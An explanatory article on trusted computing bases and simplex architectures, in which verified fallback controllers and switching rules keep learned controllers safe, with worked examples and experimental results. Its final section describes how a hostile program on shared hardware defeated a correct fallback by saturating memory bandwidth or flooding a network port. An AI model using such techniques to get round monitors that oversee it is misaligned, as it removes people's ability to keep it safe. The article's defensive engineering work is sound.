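# Where to draw the trusted core boundary in systems that mix verified and learned parts

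## What it means for part of a system to be trusted

In many engineered systems, a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, performs most of the task, and a smaller, better-understood part keeps it from causing harm. A neural network may steer an aircraft while a simple controller takes over near the edge of safe flight. A language model may operate a computer through software that limits which files it can open. A claim that such a system is safe depends on its trusted core, the set of parts and assumptions that must be correct for the claim to hold, whatever the other parts do. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the trusted core comes from computer security, where designers in the 1970s worried about malicious users of shared military computers rather than learned components.

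### Why engineers do not simply verify the network

Verifying a component means proving, usually with machine checking, that it meets a specification (an exact statement of what it must do) under stated assumptions. For a neural network f, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task as deciding whether a property ψ holds of the output f(x) for every input x in a set X. A proof must therefore cover all of X, while a test checks only one input.

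Someone has to write the specification ψ before anyone can prove that a system satisfies it. Ordinary programs often have natural specifications, such as termination, but according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), it may be unclear what correctness means for a network. For example, no known formula picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore mostly study local robustness. They take one correctly classified image and try to show that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. Such a result covers only that image and those close to it, so it gives a carmaker very little evidence about whether the car will stop.

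Even with a specification, the proof is hard to find. For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the problem is NP-complete, and the methods that always reach a definite answer can take time exponential in the size of the network. Faster methods compute an interval that certainly contains the output, and return "unknown" when the interval is too wide to show whether the specification holds. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. The fastest interval method treats the two intermediate results as unrelated and arrives at −4 to 4, so it cannot prove a true specification such as "the output never exceeds 3". The excess width compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin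 replaced a tighter method with this one in parts of their test networks, the bounds moved by 2 to 6 units at four layers and by at least 750 at six.

Verification gets harder as networks grow. The weights alone of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs fill about 4 gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory. General software verifiers do better on isolated layers and activation functions, but on whole networks their solution rate fell below 10% in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). For language models, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts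 of ten tokens. A verifier that uses the model's internals could in principle do better, but the reduction that Agarwal and colleagues work out, from a language model to a simpler mathematical machine, covers a one-layer transformer.

Learned components can still be verified. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes a network trained to meet a formal specification and reports that Marabou, a solver for such problems, can currently handle up to 68 million nodes. The approach works only if a linear property of the network is enough to make the whole system safe, and not every system has such a property. A missing specification is therefore at least as much of an obstacle as the number of weights. Attacking a network without finding a failure doesn't prove that it is safe. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls that inference invalid because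 a heuristic search doesn't check every input.

When part of a system can't be verified to the level required, designers make safety depend on other parts. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, describes two such systems in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the first, a patient recovering from major surgery can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the infusion pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In the second, an aircraft's flight guidance system is too complex for the highest certification level. It sends steering commands to an autopilot that is certified at that level, and the flight control system as a whole must still meet the same level.

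With the same effort, a smaller part can also be made more reliable than a larger one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, models reliability over a time t as R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. In this model, dividing the complexity by ten lowers the failure rate as much as multiplying the effort by ten. The formula is postulated, not measured, but it captures why engineers prefer to apply their proofs to something small.

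### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The Air Force of 1972 wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to run their own programs on it. For this purpose Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Three demands came with it:

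- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
- It must be tamperproof, since a user who can alter the monitor can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

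Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. It was not safe from tampering either, since several penetration exercises against GCOS III had already succeeded.

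*Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, defined the wider idea of a trusted computing base. This is the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Designers must build it so that everything outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". The Orange Book also warns that confidence in the base falls as the amount of code in it grows. When developers add security to a finished system, the base spreads over much of that system, and evaluators have to rely on test results instead of analysis.

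A part of a system is trusted if the safety or security property depends on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that this dependence is justified. Every installation that relied on GCOS III to keep users apart trusted it, but the penetration exercises showed that it was not trustworthy. A verified component on which no safety property depends is trustworthy but not trusted, which is harmless. Designers therefore have two separate jobs, reducing what the property depends on and gathering evidence about whatever remains.

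### The trusted core, defined

The concept of a trusted computing base needs some adjustment to fit aircraft and language-model agents. The adjusted definition depends on a safety property P, such as "the vehicle stops when commanded", and a fault model F, which states how components may misbehave, such as whether they can only produce wrong outputs or can also overwrite another component's memory. The candidates for trust are the system's components and its designers' assumptions about the world. A set K of these candidates is sufficient if P holds in every run in which all members of K are correct and everything outside K behaves in any way F allows. A trusted core for P under F is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed.

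Assumptions belong on the list because a false one does the same damage as a broken component. The Department of Defense's Orange Book treats them separately. It defines the trusted computing base as a set of mechanisms, then adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. A wrong clearance can leak secrets just as a bug can. Anderson's reference monitor also assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that guards protect the building and that the hardware works. Under the definition above, all of these assumptions belong in the core.

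The trusted core depends on the fault model. Anderson judged that a computer in the same manufacturer's HIS 6000 series could run a secure query service if users could only submit queries and not run their own programs. The service then had to check every reference to the database, and its designers and maintainers had to be reliable, because any of them could plant a hidden way around the checks. If the same users could write programs, they could attack the operating system directly. A safety claim is therefore incomplete without its fault model, and a suspiciously small core often comes with generous assumptions about what the other parts will never do.

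When a system has redundant parts, a property can have more than one trusted core, and the cores can differ between properties. Suppose a vehicle has two brakes, A and B, either of which can stop it, and a faulty brake simply fails to engage. For the vehicle to stop on command, at least one brake has to be correct, but it can be either one. The definition therefore gives a family of sets, {A} and {B}, leaving aside the command signal and whatever else both brakes need. At least one set in the family has to be correct in full. Now suppose a faulty brake can also jam on, and consider the property that the vehicle never brakes without a command. Either brake alone can violate this property, so its only core is {A, B}.

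With three computers and a majority vote, the family of sufficient sets is {voter, A, B}, {voter, A, C} and {voter, B, C}. The voter appears in every set, so no redundancy covers it. *Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the matching probabilities. If each unit works with probability r, a system that needs at least one of two units works with probability 1 − (1 − r)², and one that needs at least two of three works with probability 3r² − 2r³, provided the voter never fails. At r = 0.9 these come to 0.99 and 0.972. At r = 0.4 the majority system works with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single unit. These formulas assume that units fail independently. The family of sets doesn't need that assumption, because it shows only which parts are enough for the system to work, not how likely they are to work.

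### Sha's sorting example

Sha's best-known example is a program that sorts a list. Correct order is the critical property, and speed is merely desirable. The designer has a bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify, and a program called ComplexFastSort, which nobody has verified. In the slides, Sha compares this to an exam in which a student is sure of bubble sort but has a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct fast program earns an A, a correct slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Bubble sort therefore guarantees a B, while submitting quick sort alone carries a 50% chance of an F. Sha builds a system that gets the A when the fast program works and the B when it does not.

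1. ComplexFastSort and the bubble sort run in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other.
2. ComplexFastSort never handles the list directly. It works through a verified object called "permute", which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them.
3. A timer, set from the speed promised for ComplexFastSort, limits how long it may run.
4. If it finishes in time, the permute object goes through the list once and checks that the items are in order.
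5. If they are, that list is the output. If they are not, or if time has run out, the bubble sort sorts the items.

Step 2 reduces the work of checking the output by allowing ComplexFastSort only to rearrange the items. A correctly sorted list must be in order and contain exactly the original items. Given 5, 2, 9, a faulty program could return 1, 2, 3, which is in order but contains the wrong items. Because ComplexFastSort can only rearrange, its output always contains the right items, so the check only has to confirm their order, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n items.

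Which parts belong to the trusted core depends on which property the system must have. For example, the property might be that every list the system outputs is the correct one, or that the system outputs some list before a deadline.

| Part or assumption | Does correct output depend on it? | Does timely output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexFastSort | No | No, though the usual speed does |
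| Permute object | Yes: a changed item could pass the order check | Yes: added items would prolong the bubble sort |
| Order check | Yes: it must never accept an unsorted list | Yes: it must finish within a known time |
| Timer | No | Yes: ComplexFastSort might run for ever |
| Bubble sort | Yes | Yes |
| Separation of the virtual machines | Yes: ComplexFastSort must not touch the list after the check | Yes: it must not use up the bubble sort's processor time |
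| Maximum length of the list | No | Yes |

The timer's row shows why the two questions need separate answers. A timer that never fires can leave the user waiting forever, but it cannot make the output wrong. If it fires too early, the bubble sort just does the sorting instead. Similarly, the order check must never accept a bad list if the output is to be correct, but rejecting a good one only causes a delay.

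A guaranteed deadline has to allow for the timer's limit, the check and the bubble sort's worst case, one after the other. For 1,000 items, the check makes 999 comparisons and the bubble sort makes up to 499,500, compared with roughly 10,000 for a good fast sort. ComplexFastSort shortens the typical run but not the guaranteed deadline. Sha notes that a designer can shorten that deadline by replacing the bubble sort with a faster program, as long as the new program is also verified.

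The table shows only one of the sets of trusted parts that would suffice for correct output. In another, ComplexFastSort always sorts correctly and on time, the check never rejects a good list and the timer never fires early. The bubble sort would then never run, so its faults would not affect the output. But the designer has no evidence that ComplexFastSort is correct, so this set is of no use. Designers usually choose the set whose members somebody can show to be trustworthy.

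The guarantee holds for any sorter, and Sha points out that even a human could take ComplexFastSort's place. A neural network could too. But sorting is an unusually easy case because a quick test shows whether the answer is right. There may be no such test for a command to an aircraft's control surfaces, so Sha instead checks whether carrying out the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise.

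## The simplex architecture: a learned controller with a verified fallback

Sha developed the simplex architecture for aircraft and other moving machines. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal operation. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, can keep the system safe but usually performs worse. A switching rule decides which of the two acts. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes this as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, so a delivery robot's fallback might only brake.

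The system repeats the same control cycle many times. In the examples below, a cycle lasts between four milliseconds and two seconds.

1. Sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The switching rule uses a model of the system to predict the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
4. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state onwards, the command goes to the motors.
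5. If not, the switching rule discards the command and the fallback controller acts instead.

### Why the rule tests the resulting state

The switching rule tests whether the fallback can still keep the system safe, whereas the order check in the sorting example tests whether the output is correct. Suppose a learned driver accelerates towards a wall 200 metres away. This may be a mistake, or the driver may be about to turn. The car can still stop in both cases, so the rule doesn't need to distinguish between them.

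The switching rule must check more than whether the next state is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that physical systems have inertia, so by the time a violation is one step away it may be too late to prevent it. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away. It still won't have hit the wall a twentieth of a second later, but if its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second, it needs 18.75 metres to stop. The switching rule has to keep the car out of states like this, where it hasn't crashed yet but the fallback can no longer prevent a crash.

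### The recoverable set

The states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on form the recoverable set. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as follows. Let U be the set of unsafe states, let β(s) be the command that the fallback gives in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows one cycle later if the system carries out command a in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states such that

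- R contains no unsafe state, that is, R ∩ U = ∅; and
- whenever s is in R, f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

The switching rule must reject a command a in state s whenever f(s, a) lies outside R. Safety then follows by induction. Suppose the system is in R now. If the rule accepts the learned controller's command, the next state is in R by the rule's definition. If the rule rejects the command, the fallback keeps the next state in R by the second property. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains no unsafe states. If disturbances such as gusts of wind make the next state uncertain, the same argument works as long as the rule and the second property cover every possible next state.

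The proof makes no assumption about how the learned controller chooses its commands. It relies on the fallback, the switching rule, the model f, the measurement of the current state and the assumption that the system starts inside R, so all of these belong to the trusted core. As in the sorting example, the core also includes the isolation of the fallback from the complex software and a guarantee that the fallback runs on time.

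The rule doesn't require exact knowledge of R, because it can use a smaller set R′ inside R. It then accepts only commands that lead into R′, and the fallback still keeps the system in R whenever it acts. The smaller set makes the rule more conservative, since the fallback sometimes intervenes when no harm would have followed. A set that is too large can be unsafe, because it may contain states from which the fallback cannot prevent a violation.

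### Two ways to compute it

One method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. If V starts at or below some level c, the fallback keeps the system within the level set, the set of all states with V ≤ c. The level set therefore has the second property of a recoverable set, and a small enough c excludes every unsafe state.

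When the system under the fallback is linear, ẋ = Ax, engineers usually take V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so they choose a positive-definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. The level sets of V are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions.

Suppose a robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Let x₁ be its distance to one side of the path in metres and x₂ the rate at which x₁ changes, in metres per second. The fallback steers so that x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂. With the identity matrix for Q, the equation gives V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which falls at the rate x₁² + x₂² under the fallback. The largest level set that stays within 1 metre of the path is V ≤ 1.25. If the robot is 0.9 metres from the path and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s, V is about 1.9, so the rule must keep the robot out of that state. If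 it is at the same distance but returning at 0.5 m/s, V is about 1.0, and the learned controller may continue.

The ellipse also excludes some harmless states. A robot that is on its path but drifting sideways at 1.2 m/s has V = 1.44, which is above the limit, even though the fallback would let it drift only 0.66 metres before bringing it back.

Reachability analysis can restore some of these lost states. It starts from a set of states and computes, for each later moment, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. If all of these sets avoid the unsafe states, and one of them lies inside a region already known to be recoverable, every starting state is recoverable. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine both methods for a wheeled robot that must stay within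 1 metre of its path. They first find a small ellipsoid around the path in which the fallback is guaranteed to be stable. They then run a reachability analysis over 3.5 seconds, starting from the whole state space and splitting it into smaller and smaller cells wherever the analysis fails. The cells that pass form the recoverable set, which can have any shape.

Jäger and colleagues repeat this for different ranges of path curvature, because a state that is recoverable on a left-hand bend may not be on a right-hand one. While the robot drives, the switching rule uses only the sets for the curvatures just ahead. The offline computation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. The switching rule took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

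The computed sets are always somewhat too wide, for the same reason as the interval bounds on a neural network's output, and the excess builds up over time. Some designs therefore do part of the analysis during operation, when the current state is known and the system only has to predict a short time ahead. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), this more than doubled the verified region for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller balances upright. A third method uses barrier certificates, which are similar to Lyapunov functions. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that in a simulated microgrid (a small local power network), a rule based on a barrier certificate took control from the neural network only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

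### A car approaching an obstacle

For a car that only has to stop before a fixed obstacle, a short formula gives the recoverable set. Let v be the car's speed and τ the delay between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. During the delay the learned controller may still be accelerating, at a rate of at most a. The brakes then slow the car at the rate b. In the worst case the car covers vτ + ½aτ² during the delay, by which time its speed is v + aτ, and it needs another (v + aτ)²/(2b) to stop. The fallback must therefore take over when the distance to the obstacle falls to

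D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a 0.5 s delay, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If it accelerates throughout the delay, it covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. Braking takes 256/12 = 21.3 metres, so the fallback must take over at 29.1 metres. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Fallback must take over at |
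|---|---|
| None | 29.1 m |
| Delay of 0.25 s | 23.8 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 40.1 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 23.8 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 50.4 m |
| No acceleration during the delay | 26.3 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 95.3 m |

Near the original values, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 2.1 metres. A slow computer therefore makes the system more conservative even if its answers are perfect. Doubling the travel speed more than triples the distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

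The formula also shows what happens when an assumption is false. Suppose the rule assumes braking at 6 m/s², but the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The fallback takes over at 29.1 metres, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at 11.3 m/s. No component has failed, but the assumed braking rate, which is part of the trusted core, was wrong. An error in the measured distance can also cause a collision. The designer could assume 3 m/s² on every road, but then the fallback would take over 21 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

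### The Boeing 777's two controllers

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose flight software has two controllers. The normal controller is complex software written for the 777 to give optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws (the formulas that turn pilot inputs and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces) originally developed for the Boeing 747. By Sha's account, these laws had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope, which serves as the recoverable set.

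The normal controller is conventional software, so the example supports the architecture but provides little evidence about neural networks. Sha trusts the secondary controller because it is simple and has a long service record, and mentions no proof that it is correct. The service record is evidence, but most of it comes from a different aircraft, so someone still has to show that the old control laws suit the new airframe.

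### Neural Simplex: giving control back to the network

In early simplex designs, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the complex controller by hand. This is safe, but a vehicle whose fallback only brakes cannot finish its journey without that intervention. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues trains the neural network further while the fallback is in control, and returns control to the network automatically.

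Returning control to the network too early would make the system switch back and forth between controllers. One remedy is to simulate the network for several cycles and return control only if the switching rule would not intervene in that time. Another is to wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues use the second remedy for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, a state counts as recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away, which allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 1 centimetre for obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

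While the fallback drives, the network keeps generating commands, which go only to a simulator. If a command would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set, the training algorithm gives the network a large penalty. This penalty proved essential in a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, where Phan and colleagues also trained networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with one from the fallback and training on the replacement. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised networks never did. A network that learns only from corrected commands apparently gets no information about which of its own commands are dangerous.

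This design removes very little from the trusted core. The fallback no longer has to complete the mission, so it is easier to design, but its safety matters as much as before. The core must also ensure that control never returns to the network in a state where the switching rule would reject the network's command. The network and its training stay outside the core, so a bad update can't make the vehicle unsafe.

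The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs, and these takeovers led to about 71,000 training updates to the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after these updates. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the network less.

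Their other main case is a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. No command can take back an excessive dose, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose will stay above the danger level of 4 mmol/L once the pump is off. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the network too little initial training. On its own, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. These are large improvements, but the fallback is still necessary because the rover still failed 8 times in 1,000.

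### Black-Box Simplex: taking the fallback out of the core

A provably safe fallback can be hard to build. In the Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, the fallback may be unverified or even wrong, because a checker examines its plan before the system relies on it. One cycle works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback turns it into a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and is meant to end somewhere safe. For a car, the sequence might end with the car stopped at the side of the road.
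3. The checker simulates the whole sequence and tests whether the system would stay safe throughout, and also afterwards if it repeated the last command for ever.
4. If so, the new sequence replaces the one in storage. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old sequence stays.
5. The system carries out the first command in the stored sequence and removes it, unless it is the only one left.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if the first stored sequence is safe and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. The stored sequence then stays safe, because only another safe sequence can replace it. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about performance. The learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the checker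 accepts every safe sequence.

The trusted core no longer includes the fallback or the recoverable set that designers would otherwise compute in advance. It now includes the run-time checker, the first stored sequence, and an argument that the last state of a sequence is safe forever, which is obvious for a parked car but not for an aircraft. The model of the system was already in the core, but now it also has to run fast enough to be useful during operation. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a two-page summary of the design by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, names the more complex switching logic and the need for fast checks as the main drawback. A stored sequence also can't react to disturbances, whereas an ordinary fallback reads the sensors in every cycle. When a vehicle's speed is uncertain, its range of possible positions widens with every step, and the checker has to show that all of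 them are safe.

In the first case study, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers solved an optimisation problem in every cycle, with no guarantee of finding a good answer. The checker rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario, checks that allowed for uncertain measurements or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds or less of each 300-millisecond cycle.

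The second study simulated groups of F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks, a compressed version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which other researchers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the checker set to require 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. The networks alone also failed with 15. Both designs were safe with four aircraft, but Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the planned routes, allowing a smallest distance of 1,600 feet compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone.

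The aircraft results show that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, at least in simulation, but not that the system would run in real time. On a laptop, the simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the aircraft chose new commands every two seconds. At that speed, a single processor could simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead in each cycle, so longer plans would need faster code or more processors.

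### RSimplex: when damage changes the vehicle

All the designs so far assume that the vehicle behaves as its model predicts. Damage can make the model wrong, and the recoverable set computed from it may then contain states from which the fallback can no longer recover. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this by adding an unknown term to the model, ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t), where u is the command and f stands for everything the original model leaves out. In an undamaged vehicle f is small, but damage, such as a worn wheel that increases friction, makes it larger.

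The fallback is a robust controller, which estimates f and partly cancels its effect. Wang and colleagues prove that this controller keeps the real state within ε of the state an ideal, undamaged system would have. They start from the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, which is recoverable for the ideal system, and shrink it so that every remaining state is at least ε from the original edge. If the fallback takes over inside the smaller ellipsoid, the ideal system stays there, so the real system stays in the larger one.

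The switch occurs when the state reaches the edge of the smaller ellipsoid and is about to leave it, or when a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor estimates f by comparing the vehicle's actual motion with the motion the model predicts, and it raises the alarm when the estimate exceeds what an undamaged vehicle could produce.

The core no longer includes the assumption that the vehicle is undamaged, but it does include some weaker ones. Designers must know in advance how large f can become, there must be a minimum time between failures, and the sensors and actuators must keep working. The last assumption means that the proof doesn't cover much of what people would ordinarily call damage, such as a jammed rudder. The core also gains the robust fallback and its proof. Wang and colleagues require a verified monitor too, but its importance differs between two versions of the design. In one, the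 fallback uses the monitor's estimate to compute its commands, so an error in that estimate could be dangerous. In the other, the fallback makes its own estimate, and a missed alarm only means that the fallback takes over later, at the edge of the ellipsoid.

Wang and colleagues tested the design in simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion. Across 5,000 runs with damage at different moments, the monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed a failure that made f oscillate very fast, because it filters out high frequencies, but the state would then drift to the edge of the ellipsoid and trigger the ellipsoid rule. The monitor also did not react when faulty software sent random commands, because such commands don't change how the vehicle responds. In a run with one software failure and two physical ones, the ellipsoid rule caught the software failure about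 0.3 seconds after it began, and the fallback then kept the aircraft stable through both physical failures.

### What happened on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems with neural controllers. The first is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and that the controller must keep upright. A network with 769 parameters balances the pole, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The fallback's estimated recoverable set is again an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1. Nesti and colleagues use xᵀPx as an index of instability. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability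 and the fallback recovered it.

The proof of safety requires the rule to test the next state, but this system tests the current one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the rule reacts. They left out predicting the next state because time and computing resources were tight. The slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They also argue that the true recoverable set is much larger than their ellipsoid, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. To check the ellipsoid, they ran simulations from a grid of points on its boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable state. This is good evidence, but a proof would have to cover the points between the grid points and larger model errors.

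The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor and measures distances with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Nesti and colleagues defined three zones around the rover by experiment instead of computing a recoverable set, because its wheels slipped too much on the floor for a simple braking formula. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The rover stopped in time when it drove at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

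The zones at the sides were smaller, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues justified this partly by noting that the network can't command more than 1 m/s, which puts a property of the learned controller's software into the trusted core. They then doubled the network's output in a simulated attack, which broke the assumption. The rover still finished the course, with the zones limiting its speed in several places, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

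Jäger and colleagues measured most directly how far a guarantee can differ from a system's real behaviour. Their robot could switch between two versions of the fallback, one that could recover from more states and one that usually recovered faster. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within its limit of 1 metre from the path. It never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run.

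On the real robot, the same one-cycle prediction let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. The model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot was often beyond recovery when the fallback took over. Predicting further ahead made the rule switch earlier. With ten cycles, or half a second, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but using both together exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. With 15 cycles, every setup kept the robot within 0.69 metres.

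Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban test track. They set the prediction length to 12 cycles, between a setting that had failed and one that had worked. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run. They chose this setting from test results, so the original proof doesn't cover it. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the offline model, so that a proof could replace the tuning.

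## What must still be trusted once the core is proved correct

A proof is about a mathematical description of a system, and a real machine can depart from that description, as Jäger and colleagues' robot did. Even if every step of the proof is correct, the real system is safe only if several other things are right too:

- **The specification.** A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order".
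- **The model of the environment.** A switching rule that assumes a dry road can fail on a slippery one.
- **The code that joins verified parts to unverified ones.** It might pass a speed in kilometres per hour to a controller that expects metres per second.
- **The proof checker and the compiler.** A faulty checker can accept a wrong proof, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one.
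- **The operating system.** It has to run the verified program on time and keep other programs out of its memory.
- **The hardware.** A cosmic ray can change a bit in memory.

All of these belong to the trusted core. Nearly all the bugs that researchers have found in verified software were in these places rather than in the logic that the proofs covered.

### How an unverified program can defeat a correct fallback

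Sha gives three conditions under which a simple verified component can keep a system safe alongside complex unverified software:

- **Protection:** faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two.
- **Timeliness:** the simple component always runs within its time limits.
- **Fault tolerance:** the simple component works correctly despite every fault that the fault model allows.

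A proof about the recoverable set helps establish fault tolerance, but protection and timeliness depend mostly on the computers that run the two controllers. If both run on the same computer, the learned controller's software can delay the fallback without changing the fallback's code or data.

In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) showed that a program can crash a drone even when it can't use the fallback controller's processor cores. They used a small quadcopter controlled by a Raspberry Pi with four cores. The unverified software ran on one core, inside a container, which restricts the files, devices and other programs that software can reach. The fallback ran outside the container on the other cores. In one test, the fallback flew the drone while the container ran only a hostile program that kept reading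 or writing a large array. All four cores share a connection to main memory. The program saturated this connection, and the drone drifted away and crashed.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the flight with MemGuard, an addition to Linux that counts each core's memory accesses and restricts any core that uses up its budget until the next period begins. This time the drone wobbled briefly and recovered. In another test, a program flooded the network port through which the fallback's side received commands. The drone flew in widening circles until the switching rule detected large errors in its orientation, closed the connection and gave control to the fallback.

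These demonstrations didn't measure how often the defences work. The host ran ordinary Linux, because Chen and colleagues knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with a verified operating system. They assumed an attacker couldn't escape from the container, so the trusted core included Linux, which has over 15 million lines of code.

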